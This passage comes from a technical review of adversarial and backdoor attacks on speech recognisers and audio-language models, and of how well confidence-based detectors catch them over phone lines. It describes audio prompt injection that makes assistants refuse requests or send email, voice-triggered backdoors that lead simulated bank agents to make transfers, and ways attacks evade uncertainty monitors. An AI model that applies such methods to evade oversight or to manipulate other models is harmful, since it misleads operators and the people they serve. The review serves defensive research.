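With 100 possible answers and an accuracy of 90%, the error could reach 0.991, compared with 0.055 in the earlier calibration example. A rule that sent low-confidence results to a person for review would then send only correct ones. Actual attacks fall short of this limit but can still do damage. In *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), the strongest attack left an image classifier's accuracy unchanged, but about 20% of the classifier's most confident predictions were wrong.

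Standard defences and recalibration methods gave only limited protection in Obadinma and colleagues' tests. One defence they proposed raises low confidence scores, on the assumption that a good classifier is usually right and that an attack has probably pushed the scores down. This can improve average calibration, but it doesn't identify which inputs someone has altered. On a phone line, it would also raise the scores of calls whose low scores were justified.

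None of these attacks on the score itself involved a speech recogniser. But lowering a recogniser's confidence may not require a sophisticated attack, since ordinary background noise already does it. If a company flags even slightly uncertain calls to catch more evasive attacks, it also makes it easier for someone to trigger false alarms on purpose.

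## Attacks sent over a phone line

Almost all the attacks described so far reached the recogniser as the exact digital files the attacker had computed. A call to the shop first crosses a telephone network, which narrows the frequency range, compresses the sound and sometimes loses pieces of it. This damage removes many finely tuned alterations, but some attacks survive it. It can also make the recogniser's confidence scores less reliable on ordinary calls. The main evidence comes from the Kenansville study, which sent altered speech over a real mobile network, and from newer work on internet calls and compression.

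### An attack that only garbles transcripts

*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) presents an attack intended to help dissidents whose governments transcribe phone calls in bulk and search the text for keywords. The aim is for the person at the other end to understand every word while the machine gets the words wrong. The attack removes faint parts of the sound that recognisers rely on but people barely need. The attacker can't choose what the recogniser writes instead. The title comes from a recording of the words "no evil", which was transcribed as "Kenansville", a town in Florida.

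On the shop's phone line, this attack could turn "please check my order" into nonsense, but it couldn't reliably make the recogniser output the word "cancel". Changing a single speech sound can still cause large errors. After such a change, Google's recogniser transcribed "the emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple", and Facebook's recogniser, Wit, transcribed an eleven-word sentence as "nope".

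The researchers first tested the attack without a phone, on recordings of the 1,000 most common English words. It eventually fooled all five recognisers at least 85% of the time while the words stayed intelligible. Google's model for phone calls, trained on call audio, withstood stronger alterations than its standard model.

### The mobile-network test

In the final version of the study, the researchers tested recordings that had already fooled the recognisers. They sent them through Twilio (an internet calling service) and AT&T's 4G network to an iPhone 6, then transcribed the received audio. They tried two versions of the attack, which split the sound into parts in different ways. One held up better over the call, and only DeepSpeech and Wit consistently resisted that version.

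In one set of tests, sending audio over the mobile network changed the waveform more than the Kenansville attack did, with a mean squared error of 0.0181 compared with an average of 0.0067 for the attack. A change that large would probably ruin an attack that depends on exact waveform values at each instant, but Kenansville works by removing parts of the sound, and the network doesn't restore them.

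Any wrong transcript counts as a success for an untargeted attack, so the phone network's own damage to the audio may have caused some of the successes. The researchers describe no control test in which they sent unaltered words over the same network. Random damage is very unlikely to help a targeted attack, which needs a specific transcript such as "cancel". *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey that shares authors with the Kenansville study, compared 18 attacks on speech systems. Kenansville was the only one that its inventors had shown to work over the telephone network.

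### What listeners heard

The researchers also checked whether people could understand the altered speech over the phone. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and played them a recorded conversation of about a minute in an automated call. The participants didn't know that parts of the recording had been altered. In one of these parts, a recogniser had transcribed "How's work going?" as "posmothdro". Of the 89 recruits, 23 didn't finish and five had taken part twice, which left 61 people.

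| Voice in the recording | Correct on unaltered speech | Correct on altered speech |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 60 of 61 (98.4%) | 56 of 61 (91.8%) |
| Female | 60 of 61 (98.4%) | 61 of 61 (100%) |

Abdullah and colleagues concluded that the alterations did not hinder understanding, but their statistics don't support a conclusion that strong. The difference in accuracy had a p-value of 0.024, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the alterations had no effect. They called it not significant because they used a threshold of 0.01, but it would be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05. The average accuracies in their test, 0.98 and 0.90, are also further apart than the 98% and 96% obtained by pooling the counts in the table.

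A separate manual check found that 11% of the participants' transcriptions were incorrect. Most of these were missing sentences from the start of the recording, and none contained a misheard word. The alterations may therefore have made listening slightly harder, but more than nine in ten people still understood the affected words. They listened over a real phone call, which is closer to the shop's situation than the soundproofed room in Schönherr and colleagues' listening test.

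### A detector that compares transcripts

The study tested one detector, temporal dependency, which compares the transcript of half a recording with the transcript of the whole. Abdullah and colleagues ran it on 266 adversarial and 534 benign recordings using Google's service. The AUROC was 0.527, barely better than guessing, whereas the detector's inventors had reported 0.936 for earlier attacks. The detector probably did poorly because Kenansville damages every part of a recording separately, so the first half is garbled in much the same way with or without the second.

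Google's service returned no transcript for 20% of the attack recordings, or about 53 of them. The researchers left these out because two empty transcripts agree perfectly, so the detector would have treated the attacks as normal. A phone system could catch such calls without a detector by flagging any caller who speaks for several seconds but produces no text. If the detector had ranked every empty transcript as more suspicious than all the ordinary recordings, the AUROC would have been 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.527, or about 0.62.

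This test checked whether transcripts were consistent and didn't measure the recogniser's confidence. A recogniser can produce the same wrong words twice, with low confidence both times. DistriBlock, which does measure uncertainty, later had an average AUROC of 0.898 on Kenansville attacks. Neither test used recordings that had passed through a phone call.

### What a call does to small alterations

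A traditional phone call carries 8,000 samples per second, half as many as the recordings that DeepSpeech takes. It can't reproduce frequencies above 4 kHz, so any part of an alteration above that limit is lost. Compression then discards details that listeners are unlikely to miss, and an attacker who wants to stay inaudible has reason to hide changes in those details.

The network also sends sound in small packets, some of which arrive late or not at all. According to *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2021), a loss of up to 2% is normal. An experiment in the Kenansville study roughly imitates much heavier losses. When the researchers deleted 20% of the sound from 100 single-word recordings, in 20-millisecond pieces, Google's service got 26% of the words wrong. With 35% deleted in 35-millisecond pieces, it got 71% wrong.

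*When Evil Calls* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2022) measured how five internet calling services, including Zoom and Microsoft Teams, alter audio. Packet losses of around 4% had little effect on sound quality, perhaps because the services send extra data to repair gaps, but higher losses noticeably reduced it in most of them. All five weakened low and high frequencies. Even on a fast connection, the same recording arrived with small random differences each time, so an attacker can't calculate exactly what the recogniser will receive.

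They then tested eight earlier attack methods with Zoom between the attacker and the recogniser, making ten recordings with each. Six methods never succeeded, one succeeded once, and one succeeded all ten times, but with noise about 6 decibels louder than its inventors had needed without Zoom. Kenansville was among the six that failed, which is hard to reconcile with the mobile-network test. They don't explain what counted as success for an attack with no target phrase.

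### Does compression remove attacks?

Results like these have encouraged the belief that compression alone is a defence. Prescott and colleagues tested this on Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 with an untargeted attack designed without accounting for compression. They compressed the audio with two conventional formats, MP3 and Opus, and three neural codecs, which compress sound with a trained network. The table shows the percentage of words each recogniser got wrong.

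| Recording | Whisper | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary speech, uncompressed | 5.3% | 3.9% |
| Attack, uncompressed | 38.5% | 10.1% |
| Attack, then MP3 | 19.6% | 17.5% |
| Attack, then Opus | 19.2% | 16.7% |
| Attack, then the best neural codec | 8.9% | 5.2% |

MP3 and Opus halved Whisper's errors but increased wav2vec's by more than half, because such strong compression itself damages the audio. The neural codecs reduced errors for both recognisers. Against a standard attack that allowed for the codec, Whisper's error rate stayed at about 7% even with a noise limit five times as high. A better-designed attack caused many more errors and removed much of the neural codecs' advantage. The first tailored attack had made the defence look stronger than it was, as had happened with the image detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested.

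Targeted attacks can survive compression too. Liu and colleagues' attack for internet calls succeeded close to 100% of the time against Google's service, across all five calling services. The attacker needed to see only the final transcripts, not confidence scores. The alterations were on average about 17 decibels quieter than the original sound, but much louder than those in Carlini and Wagner's first audio attack. Liu and colleagues also hid commands in everyday noises, such as a passing aircraft, a different task from changing one word in a caller's sentence.

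*Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs* (Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues, 2026) covers a situation closer to the shop's. In one test case, an audio-language model ran a bank's voice agent, and the attacker altered a routine customer request to make the model give a particular reply, such as confirming a transfer. Roh and colleagues compared a conventional attack with one designed around how codecs work, at the same noise level and with the same preparation for compression. The table shows the share of 50 recordings that made one model give the attacker's chosen reply.

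| Compression | Conventional attack | Codec-aware attack |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, 64 kilobits per second | 24% | 80% |
| Opus, 128 kilobits per second | 26% | 88% |
| MP3, 64 kilobits per second | 22% | 74% |
| MP3, 128 kilobits per second | 24% | 88% |
| AAC, 128 kilobits per second | 0% | 2% |

The codec-aware attack was designed to survive only Opus, yet it worked almost as well after MP3 compression. AAC, a format common in music streaming, stopped it on this model but not on another, where 66% of the attacks still succeeded at the same bitrate. Stronger compression helped more. On the second model, the attack's success rate fell from 82% without compression to 36% with Opus at 16 kilobits per second.

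These attacks were clearly audible, since the noise in the comparison was only about 6 decibels quieter than the speech. The main tests also left out G.711, a telephone codec that many internet calls use. An attack made for one model didn't work on the other two. The results show that compression doesn't always remove attacks, but they don't establish that a quiet alteration would survive an ordinary phone call.

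### What a call does to confidence

None of these phone and compression experiments reported confidence scores. Research on unaltered speech gives some idea of what would happen to honest callers. *Factors affecting ASR performance* (2026) tested recognisers on Indian languages and found that narrow-band 2G calls made transcripts significantly worse, while transcripts of wider-band 3G to 5G calls were close in quality to those of clean recordings. Another person talking in the background reduced transcript quality the most.

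A phone line's narrow band may matter more than the compression that follows it. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) found this for a related task, marking when each word starts and stops. Cutting the audio to 8,000 samples per second raised the most accurate program's average error from 19.1 to 25.3 milliseconds. Adding any of five compression formats afterwards left the error between 25.3 and 26.8 milliseconds.

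Confidence scores tend to become less reliable when transcripts do, according to research that Kuhn and colleagues review. *Improving Confidence Estimation on Out-of-Domain Data for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2021) warns that confidence estimators, models trained to predict whether a transcript is right, can degrade severely on unfamiliar speech. Its recogniser was trained on audiobooks, and the test data included recorded telephone conversations. Adapting the estimator with automatic transcripts of the new speech and an extra language model greatly improved its confidence scores without changing the recogniser. An operator could therefore restore some of the lost reliability, but would need speech from the kind of calls it handles.

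A phone line's effect on a detector depends on whether the line raises uncertainty equally for ordinary and altered speech. In the earlier example of nine calls, a threshold of 0.35 nats, chosen on clean recordings, flagged one of the five ordinary calls. If the line adds 0.12 nats to every ordinary call and nothing to the altered ones, the same threshold flags two ordinary calls, and the AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.65. If the line adds 0.12 nats to all nine calls, their ranking doesn't change and the AUROC stays at 0.85, but the threshold still flags two ordinary calls.

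Altered calls could have either high or low entropy. If the network weakens an attack without defeating it, the recogniser may give "cancel" only a slightly higher probability than "check", which would raise the entropy. But an attacker who expects losses on the line has a reason to make "cancel" much more probable from the start, and enough of that margin may remain to make the recogniser confident. The dropout experiment indirectly supports the second possibility, since attacks built to survive noise reduction were harder to detect than standard ones.

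## Attacks that leave the model confident

Several recent studies describe attacks that leave confidence high, so an alarm for low confidence can't catch them. Some audio-language models, which respond to sound directly, gave wrong answers almost as confidently as right ones. Other attacks make Whisper stop before it writes anything, which leaves no words to score. If someone has tampered with a recogniser during its training, the warning sign may even be unusually low entropy, meaning unusually high confidence.

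### Output scores in audio-language models

*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests several defences against its own attack, AudioHijack. A user asks an assistant to process a recording, for example to summarise a meeting. Someone else has altered the recording to make the assistant do something different, such as refuse the request or send an email. The attack's average success rates across 13 models ranged from 79 to 96%.

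One of the detectors hides part of the audio from the model and measures how much the model's output scores change. Adversarial audio is assumed to be brittle, so hiding part of it should change the scores more than hiding part of an ordinary recording. The change is measured by adding the Kullback–Leibler divergences in both directions, which would give 1.71 nats for the two phone-line distributions compared earlier (0.50 + 1.21).

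The AUROC was 0.71 to 0.85, depending on how much audio the detector hid. At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the detector flagged 21 to 36% of ordinary recordings and missed the same share of attacks. On the shop's phone line, that would mean at least 210 false alarms per 1,000 ordinary calls.

Chen and colleagues argue that the models were overconfident about the attack audio, so hiding part of it had less effect. But the detector measures changes in the scores, and a small change doesn't prove that confidence was high to begin with. A direct test would compare the entropy of the models' responses to altered and ordinary recordings, as the digit recogniser experiment did.

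Two other defences did worse. *WaveGuard*'s processing methods had separated standard attacks from ordinary speech almost perfectly on DeepSpeech, but here their AUROCs were below 0.6. Chen and colleagues had to compare output scores instead of transcripts, because a language model can word the same answer in many ways. They also suspect that the processing failed to remove the attack, whose alterations resemble natural echo. The other defence, which had the model check whether its response fitted the user's request, caught 28% of the attacks and flagged 4% of ordinary responses. It almost always missed attacks that made the model refuse a request, since a refusal can look like a legitimate answer.

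A detector based on attention weights did much better. These weights determine how strongly each part of the input influences the next token, and the attack shifted them away from the user's request and towards the altered recording. A classifier trained on these shifts caught 93% of the attacks (its recall), and 98% of the recordings it flagged were attacks (its precision). If the test contained equal numbers of attacks and ordinary recordings, the classifier wrongly flagged about 2% of the ordinary ones.

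When the researchers weakened the attack's effect on attention to avoid this detector, the detector's recall fell to 0.69 and its precision to 0.90. Assuming equal numbers of adversarial and normal recordings again, the false positive rate would be about 8%. The attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points. The detector also requires access to the model's internals, which commercial speech services rarely provide.

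### Wrong answers with high confidence

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) measured confidence directly during untargeted attacks on models that answer questions about videos. The attacks changed only the soundtrack.

Their confidence score is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A two-token answer with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, for example, has a confidence of the square root of 0.72, or about 0.85. The next table gives the results for seven attacks on one model, VideoLLaMA2, as it answered multiple-choice questions. Success is the share of originally correct answers that became wrong. The last column gives roughly how many decibels louder the original sound was than the noise, so a negative number means the noise was louder.

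| What the attack tried to disrupt | Success | Confidence, original | Confidence, attacked | Sound above noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of the following at once | 96% | 0.930 | 0.850 | −6.2 |
| The model's encoding of the sound | 89% | 0.930 | 0.800 | −1.8 |
| Attention to the sound | 56% | 0.935 | 0.712 | 0.3 |
| Attention to the picture | 19% | 0.935 | 0.838 | −1.0 |
| The overall pattern of attention | 17% | 0.798 | 0.713 | 0.1 |
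| Internal states of the language model | 15% | 0.930 | 0.822 | 0.6 |
| The probability of the right answer | 10% | 0.816 | 0.756 | −11.5 |

The combined attack cut the model's accuracy from 95.6% to 3.9% but lowered its average confidence by only 0.08. A company that had a person review every answer with confidence below 0.80 would probably still miss many of these wrong answers.

Every attack in the table lowered confidence. The two smallest drops, 0.06 and 0.08, came from the two attacks with the loudest noise, which fits the earlier argument that an attacker can keep confidence higher by making the noise louder. The comparison is rough because Hussain and colleagues measured confidence only on the questions where an attack succeeded, so each row covers a different set of questions.

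On a second task, describing a video in free text, confidence gave almost no warning. The combined attack made 59% of the previously correct descriptions wrong, but average confidence fell only from 0.650 to 0.642. None of the seven attacks changed average confidence by more than 0.010. For a third task, answering questions about musical performances, the paper's column labels and calculated differences contradict each other on whether confidence rose or fell.

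Hussain and colleagues conclude that monitoring a model's uncertainty would have trouble detecting such attacks, but they didn't test a detector, and averages alone don't show how much the two groups' confidence scores overlap. Suppose confidence is normally distributed in both groups, with means of 0.93 and 0.85. The AUROC would be about 0.65 if the standard deviation were 0.15 in each group, but about 0.97 if it were 0.03.

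The results also concern answers about videos, not transcripts. A multiple-choice answer may be only a token or two long, and the model can use the picture and the wording of the question as well as the sound. The combined attack's noise raised Whisper's word error rate by 49 percentage points, but the researchers didn't measure Whisper's confidence. The noise was much louder than in the targeted attacks on speech recognisers, so a listener would notice it.

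### How well uncertainty finds ordinary errors

Audio-language models are often confidently wrong about unaltered recordings too. Kuan, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Walking Through Uncertainty*, compared five measures of uncertainty on three models. Their tests used AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer ranks as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one.

Two of the measures use token probabilities. Predictive entropy is the average negative log probability of ten sampled answers, and a second version divides it by the number of tokens so that long answers don't automatically look uncertain. Semantic entropy groups the ten answers by meaning. If six are versions of "the caller wants to cancel" and four are versions of "the caller wants to check", the groups have shares of 0.6 and 0.4, and the entropy is 0.67 nats. If all ten mean the same thing in different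 words, the entropy is zero. A simpler version for multiple-choice questions counts how often the model picks each option. The fifth measure is the probability the model gives to "true" when prompted to judge whether its own answer is right.

| Measure | Understanding and reasoning | Invented sounds and unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.54–0.72 | 0.55–0.81 |
| Predictive entropy per token | 0.58–0.73 | 0.62–0.81 |
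| Semantic entropy | 0.67–0.84 | 0.71–0.83 |
| Semantic entropy, multiple choice | 0.65–0.85 | 0.70–0.82 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.61–0.82 | 0.44–0.89 |

Semantic entropy was the more reliable signal on the reasoning tests. The best measure depended on the model for questions that asked about sounds missing from the recording or that the recording couldn't answer. The model's own judgement ranged from worse than guessing to the best result in the table.

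That best result, 0.89, came from the model Audio Flamingo 3, which answered only 18% of the questions in that test correctly. Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, suggest that the order of the options may explain the low accuracy. The test always put "can't be answered" last, and the same model was right only 19.7% of the time when the correct option was last, compared with 54.5% when it was in other positions. They therefore rotated the correct answer through every position.

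Their ranking of the measures also differed. First-token probability had the highest average AUROC, 0.740, followed by first-token entropy at 0.735. Disagreement among ten sampled answers, which had done well in Kuan and colleagues' tests, averaged 0.708 and required generating ten extra answers per question.

The difference may come from where the two studies measured uncertainty. Grace and Wang told the models to begin with the letter of their chosen option, so the first token contained the whole decision. Kuan and colleagues combined the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, including words that had little to do with the choice. When Grace and Wang removed the options and let the models answer freely, the highest entropy of any token did better overall than the first token's entropy. It averaged 0.694, about the same as semantic entropy at 0.697.

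Grace and Wang also removed the audio, leaving only the question and the options. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points, but entropy rose only from about 0.058 to 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, a model that gave four options equal probability would score about 0.12. The models were therefore often fairly confident in their answers to questions about a recording they hadn't received. Uncertainty also predicted errors less well, with the AUROC of the first-token probability falling by 0.108. Since removing the recording raised uncertainty so little, altering it may also have little effect, although neither study tested attacks.

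Flagging an uncertain answer is useful only if a person or system can then improve it. Kuan and colleagues sent uncertain questions to a slower mode in which the model first described the audio and then reasoned step by step. This raised a model's accuracy from 71% to 76% on one test. On another, where the slower mode was less accurate than answering directly, accuracy fell from 59% to 58%.

### When Whisper stops early

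Whisper can output an end-of-text token at any step, which ends transcription of that stretch of audio. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, retested a 2024 attack that makes Whisper output this token first. The attacker adds a noise of 0.64 seconds or less before the speech, and the same noise works on most recordings.

Tests of the attack used 250 recordings of talks and two of the smaller versions of Whisper, tiny and small. The transcript came back empty for 93% of the recordings with tiny and 94% with small. The average transcript length fell from about 123 tokens to 10 with tiny and 8 with small.

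In recognisers like Whisper, a word's confidence comes from the output distributions at the steps where the recogniser writes it. If the recogniser stops before reaching a word, those steps never take place, so the word has no score. If the transcript is empty, the average confidence over its words is undefined, and a rule that flags any call containing a word below 0.80 would let the call through.

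A company with access to Whisper's internals could check the probability of the end-of-text token. But the attack is designed to make that probability as high as possible, so this check would probably indicate high confidence too.

A partly missing transcript could do more harm than an empty one. Suppose a caller says "cancel my order, no, wait, keep it" and the recogniser stops after "order". Each word in the transcript could have a confidence score of 0.98, and rightly so, because the caller did say it, but the shop would still cancel the order. Wong and Shen tested a version of the attack that allowed a few tokens before the end, though they didn't try to stop Whisper at a chosen point. In one test, the attack cut the transcripts from Whisper's tiny model to about two tokens on average.

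A company could catch many of these calls by comparing the length of the transcript with the length of the speech, since ten seconds of talking should produce more than one word. A similar check for empty transcripts would have helped against Kenansville. The length check doesn't use confidence, and it would miss a transcript that lost only its last few words.

A noise made for one of the two Whisper versions tested failed on the other, and Wong and Shen didn't test the larger versions. Most of their results come from a single run. Of the defences tested, a filter that removed frequencies above roughly 6.5 to 7 kHz weakened the attack most, while mu-law compression, which is common in telephony, didn't weaken it. They tried these defences only on the tiny version and didn't send the audio through a real phone call.

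### Backdoors and unusually low entropy

A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker builds into a model during training. The model behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a particular tone, and then gives the output the attacker chose. A shop could get a backdoored model by installing a recogniser that someone else trained or adapted.

In an ordinary attack, the altered sound has to compete with the original speech, and this conflict can raise the entropy of the model's output. A backdoored model has learned from examples that the trigger determines the output, so there may be little conflict to raise the entropy. *SpeechGuard* (Xin and Lv, 2026), first presented at a conference in 2024, therefore treats low entropy as the warning sign.

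Clear speech also produces low entropy, so low entropy alone cannot reveal an attack. The method, adapted from an image detector called STRIP, mixes a different sound into each of several copies of the recording and averages the entropy of the model's predictions. The added sounds should make an ordinary recording harder to recognise, so the detector flags recordings whose mean entropy stays below a threshold. In the phone-line example, three mixed copies of a clearly spoken "check" might have entropies of 0.88, 1.18 and 0.88 nats, averaging 0.98. If a recording contains a trigger for "cancel", the model might still give "cancel" a probability of 0.97 in every copy, which keeps the mean at 0.17 nats.

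This reverses the usual rule, so an alarm for high entropy would miss the triggered recording. The dropout detector would also miss it if all 50 of its transcripts said "cancel".

Xin and Lv set the threshold from 1,000 ordinary recordings, so the detector needs no examples of the trigger. They tested it on small convolutional and recurrent networks, using each type for two tasks, recognising ten spoken commands and recognising spoken digits. The table shows the percentage of triggered recordings that the detector missed when it flagged 1% of ordinary ones.

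| Network and task | Random noise | Environmental sound | 6 kHz tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, commands | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Convolutional, digits | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Recurrent, commands | 2.9 | 16.1 | 10.0 |
| Recurrent, digits | 5.9 | 11.4 | 7.3 |

The detector caught at least 84% of the triggered recordings in every test at a false positive rate of 1%, which is about what the shop's staff could handle. But these models assign one of ten labels to a short clip. A backdoor in a full recogniser, which transcribes whole sentences, might change only one word and leave the rest as sensitive to mixed-in sound as usual. The triggers were also easy to separate from speech. Xin and Lv call the 6 kHz tone inaudible, although that frequency is well within the range of human hearing.

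In *STEP*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the low-entropy rule on a wider range of triggers and compared it with their own detector, also called STEP. Their main experiments used a model that identifies which of 251 people is speaking.

| Trigger | AUROC, low-entropy rule | AUROC, STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Added tone | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| Ultrasonic tone | >0.999 | 1.000 |
| Environmental sound | 1.000 | 0.999 |
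| Hidden change of pitch and spectrum | 0.916 | 0.973 |
| Musical effect | 0.884 | 0.950 |
| Emotional tone of voice | 0.766 | 0.977 |
| Echo of a particular room | 0.762 | 0.957 |

The low-entropy rule was nearly perfect when the trigger was a separate sound. It did much worse when the trigger was a quality of the whole recording, such as echo or emotion, because mixing in other speech disturbs that quality, which may stop the backdoor from working.

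STEP checks for two kinds of abnormal behaviour: an answer that stays the same when other speech is mixed in, and an answer that changes after a mild alteration, such as slight noise or a different echo. It uses only the model's final answers, so it would work with a service that reports no confidence scores, but it needs 26 extra runs per recording. On spoken commands, its average AUROC was between 0.915 and 0.975, depending on the network. Wang and colleagues didn't test it on full transcripts.

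### A backdoor triggered by one person's voice

In October 2026, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues at Imperial College London reported a backdoor that needs no added sound. In *You Are the Trigger*, they adapted recognisers to transcribe most people normally but malfunction when one chosen person spoke. The recording is unaltered, so a detector that looks for tampering in the audio will find none.

The main target was the actor Judi Dench, and the attacker needed only two minutes of her real speech, plus cloned speech. In the simplest test, the recogniser replaced her words with "I am hacked". On new recordings of her, this happened 90.2% of the time with a medium-sized version of Whisper and 97.0% with NVIDIA's Parakeet. The false positive rates on other speakers were 1.7% and 0%, respectively. With four other actors as targets, the success rate on Whisper was 50 to 68%.

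A second backdoor added or removed a "not", which could turn "I don't want to cancel" into "I do want to cancel". It worked on 35% of the recordings where such a change was possible. A third inserted a request for a $5,000 bank transfer into the transcript more than nine times out of ten. The researchers passed these transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank. With transcripts from Whisper, the agents made the transfer in 48 to 82% of cases, depending on the agent.

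No published study appears to have measured the recogniser's confidence in these false transcripts. The fixed phrase would probably score high, since training repeatedly rewarded the recogniser for producing exactly those words. Confidence is harder to predict where the "not" is missing. A backdoor that works only a third of the time may leave "do" and "don't" with similar probabilities, which would raise the entropy at that word.

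The low-entropy rule might not help much either. A person's voice runs through the whole recording, as do the emotion and echo triggers on which the rule did worst. Mixing in another speaker could hide the voice. Mild damage to the audio had less effect, and the Whisper backdoor still worked 81% of the time with moderate background noise.

Limiting the audio to the frequencies of a traditional phone line reduced the backdoor's average success rate to 53%, but the standard deviation over three training runs was 49 percentage points. With that mean and spread, the backdoor must have worked almost always in one run and almost never in another, so a phone line is unreliable protection.

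More promising defences act on the model before it handles any calls. Krčo and colleagues found that further training on ordinary speech removed the backdoor from Whisper. *Say a few words, and a rigged AI asks for $5,000* (Zorz, 2026) reports that this didn't require recordings of the target, but that Qwen, an audio-language model, kept much of its backdoor after the same training. Disguising callers' voices also helped until the attacker trained the backdoor on disguised speech.

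A company could also compare the recogniser's accuracy with that of the original model. On the English recordings in one multilingual collection, the "I am hacked" backdoor raised Whisper's word error rate from 6.7% to 13.2%, even though none of the speakers triggered it. The backdoor would be harder to detect this way in Parakeet, whose error rate on the same recordings rose only from 9.2% to 10.3%.

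## Commercial confidence scores on ordinary speech

Many companies buy speech recognition as an online service, which usually returns only a transcript and a confidence score for each word. These companies can't run most of the detectors described so far, because those need the recogniser's output distributions or other internal data. No published study appears to have tested a commercial confidence score as a detector of adversarial audio. However, research on unaltered speech shows that the scores identify ordinary mistakes only moderately well, and it also shows which callers they are likely to flag wrongly.

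### Nine recognisers on the same recordings

Kuhn and colleagues transcribed the same 90 three-minute English recordings with eight commercial services and Whisper. They aligned the 810 transcripts with correct ones, which produced 394,348 pairs of words, and labelled each word as right or wrong. They then used the confidence scores to detect errors, flagging every word that scored below a threshold.

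In the table, precision is the share of flagged words that were wrong, recall is the share of wrong words that the detector flagged, and AUROC measures how well the scores separate wrong words from right ones. For each transcript, Kuhn and colleagues chose the threshold with the best balance of precision and recall, and the table gives the average.

| Recogniser | Word error rate | Mean confidence | Best threshold | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
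|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.78 |
| Deepgram | 12% | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Google | 24% | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| IBM | 15% | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Rev AI | 8% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Speechmatics | 5% | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| SpeechText.AI | 13% | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
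| Whisper | 8% | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.83 |

About half of the flagged words were correct, and about half of the errors went unflagged. These figures are optimistic because they assume the best threshold for each transcript, which can't be known until someone has corrected the transcript.

Suppose a recogniser gets 60 of every 1,000 words wrong, and its confidence scores flag errors with a precision and recall of 0.5. It flags 30 of the 60 wrong words and 30 of the 940 correct ones. If the false flags fell at random, 28% of correctly transcribed ten-word requests would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, since low scores tend to cluster in difficult recordings, but the shop's staff can check only about 1% of calls.

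The scores were better at ranking whole recordings than individual words. The correlation between a transcript's mean confidence and its word error rate was between −0.42 and −0.88, depending on the recogniser, while the correlation between a word's score and its correctness was only 0.27 to 0.54. The two ranges aren't strictly comparable, because a correlation with a yes-or-no label tends to be small when errors are rare. Still, they suggest that a company can use the scores to find bad phone connections more easily than a single planted word such as "cancel".

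### Why a threshold doesn't transfer

The best threshold was 0.55 for AssemblyAI and 0.94 for Google. A company that switched from Google to AssemblyAI and kept its threshold of 0.94 could expect many more flags, because AssemblyAI's mean score was only 0.92. A company that switched the other way and kept 0.55 would probably flag very few words.

Vendors' confidence scores don't all measure the same thing. Deepgram's *Understanding word confidence scores* defines the score as a calibrated probability. Medallia's *Confidence scores*, which documents transcription software for call centres, describes the scores as relative values that can't be meaningfully compared between recognisers. In Kuhn and colleagues' test, Google's mean confidence was 0.94 although its word error rate was 24%, while IBM's mean of 0.87 was close to its accuracy.

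The best threshold also varied between recordings, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for Google and IBM but 0.22 for Whisper. Whisper's best threshold could be 0.48 on one recording and 0.92 on another, and both would be within one standard deviation of its average.

Hernandez, Arias-Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-Guided Error Correction for Disordered Speech Recognition*, found similar variation with a single recogniser and type of score. They used a language model to correct transcripts of people with Parkinson's disease or dysarthria, a disorder of the muscles used in speaking. In one version, the model corrected only sentences with at least one word scoring below a threshold. The best threshold was 0.90 for one set of recordings, 0.50 for another and 0.60 for a third. On the third set, correcting every sentence raised the word error rate from 10.8% to 20.0%, while correcting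 only the flagged sentences gave a rate of 10.7%.

Vendors also calculate scores for whole transcripts differently. For one of its models in live use, Deepgram reports the median of the word scores. In the earlier ten-word request, where nine words score 0.98 and "cancel" scores 0.55, the mean is 0.94 but the median is 0.98, so the low score for "cancel" doesn't affect the median. Medallia averages the words in each utterance and then averages the utterances in the call. If one utterance in a 20-utterance call drops from 0.98 to 0.94, the call's score falls by only 0.002.

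### Missing words have no score

Kuhn and colleagues excluded 7,489 spoken words that the recogniser had left out. Like the words lost when Whisper stops early, these have no confidence score, so no threshold can flag them. Judging by the average word error rate of 11%, the excluded words made up nearly a fifth of all errors.

In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a separate detector for missing words. It uses the recogniser's internal representation of the audio to find places where the recogniser skipped speech. On recordings of financial calls with artificial damage, such as noise, echo and lost packets, it found 45% of the missing words at a false positive rate of 4.7%. It found 63% when the damage consisted of missing pieces of sound, but only 20% when it was echo combined with noise. Customers of an online service couldn't use this method because they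 don't have access to the recogniser's internal representation.

### Highlighting doubtful words for human editors

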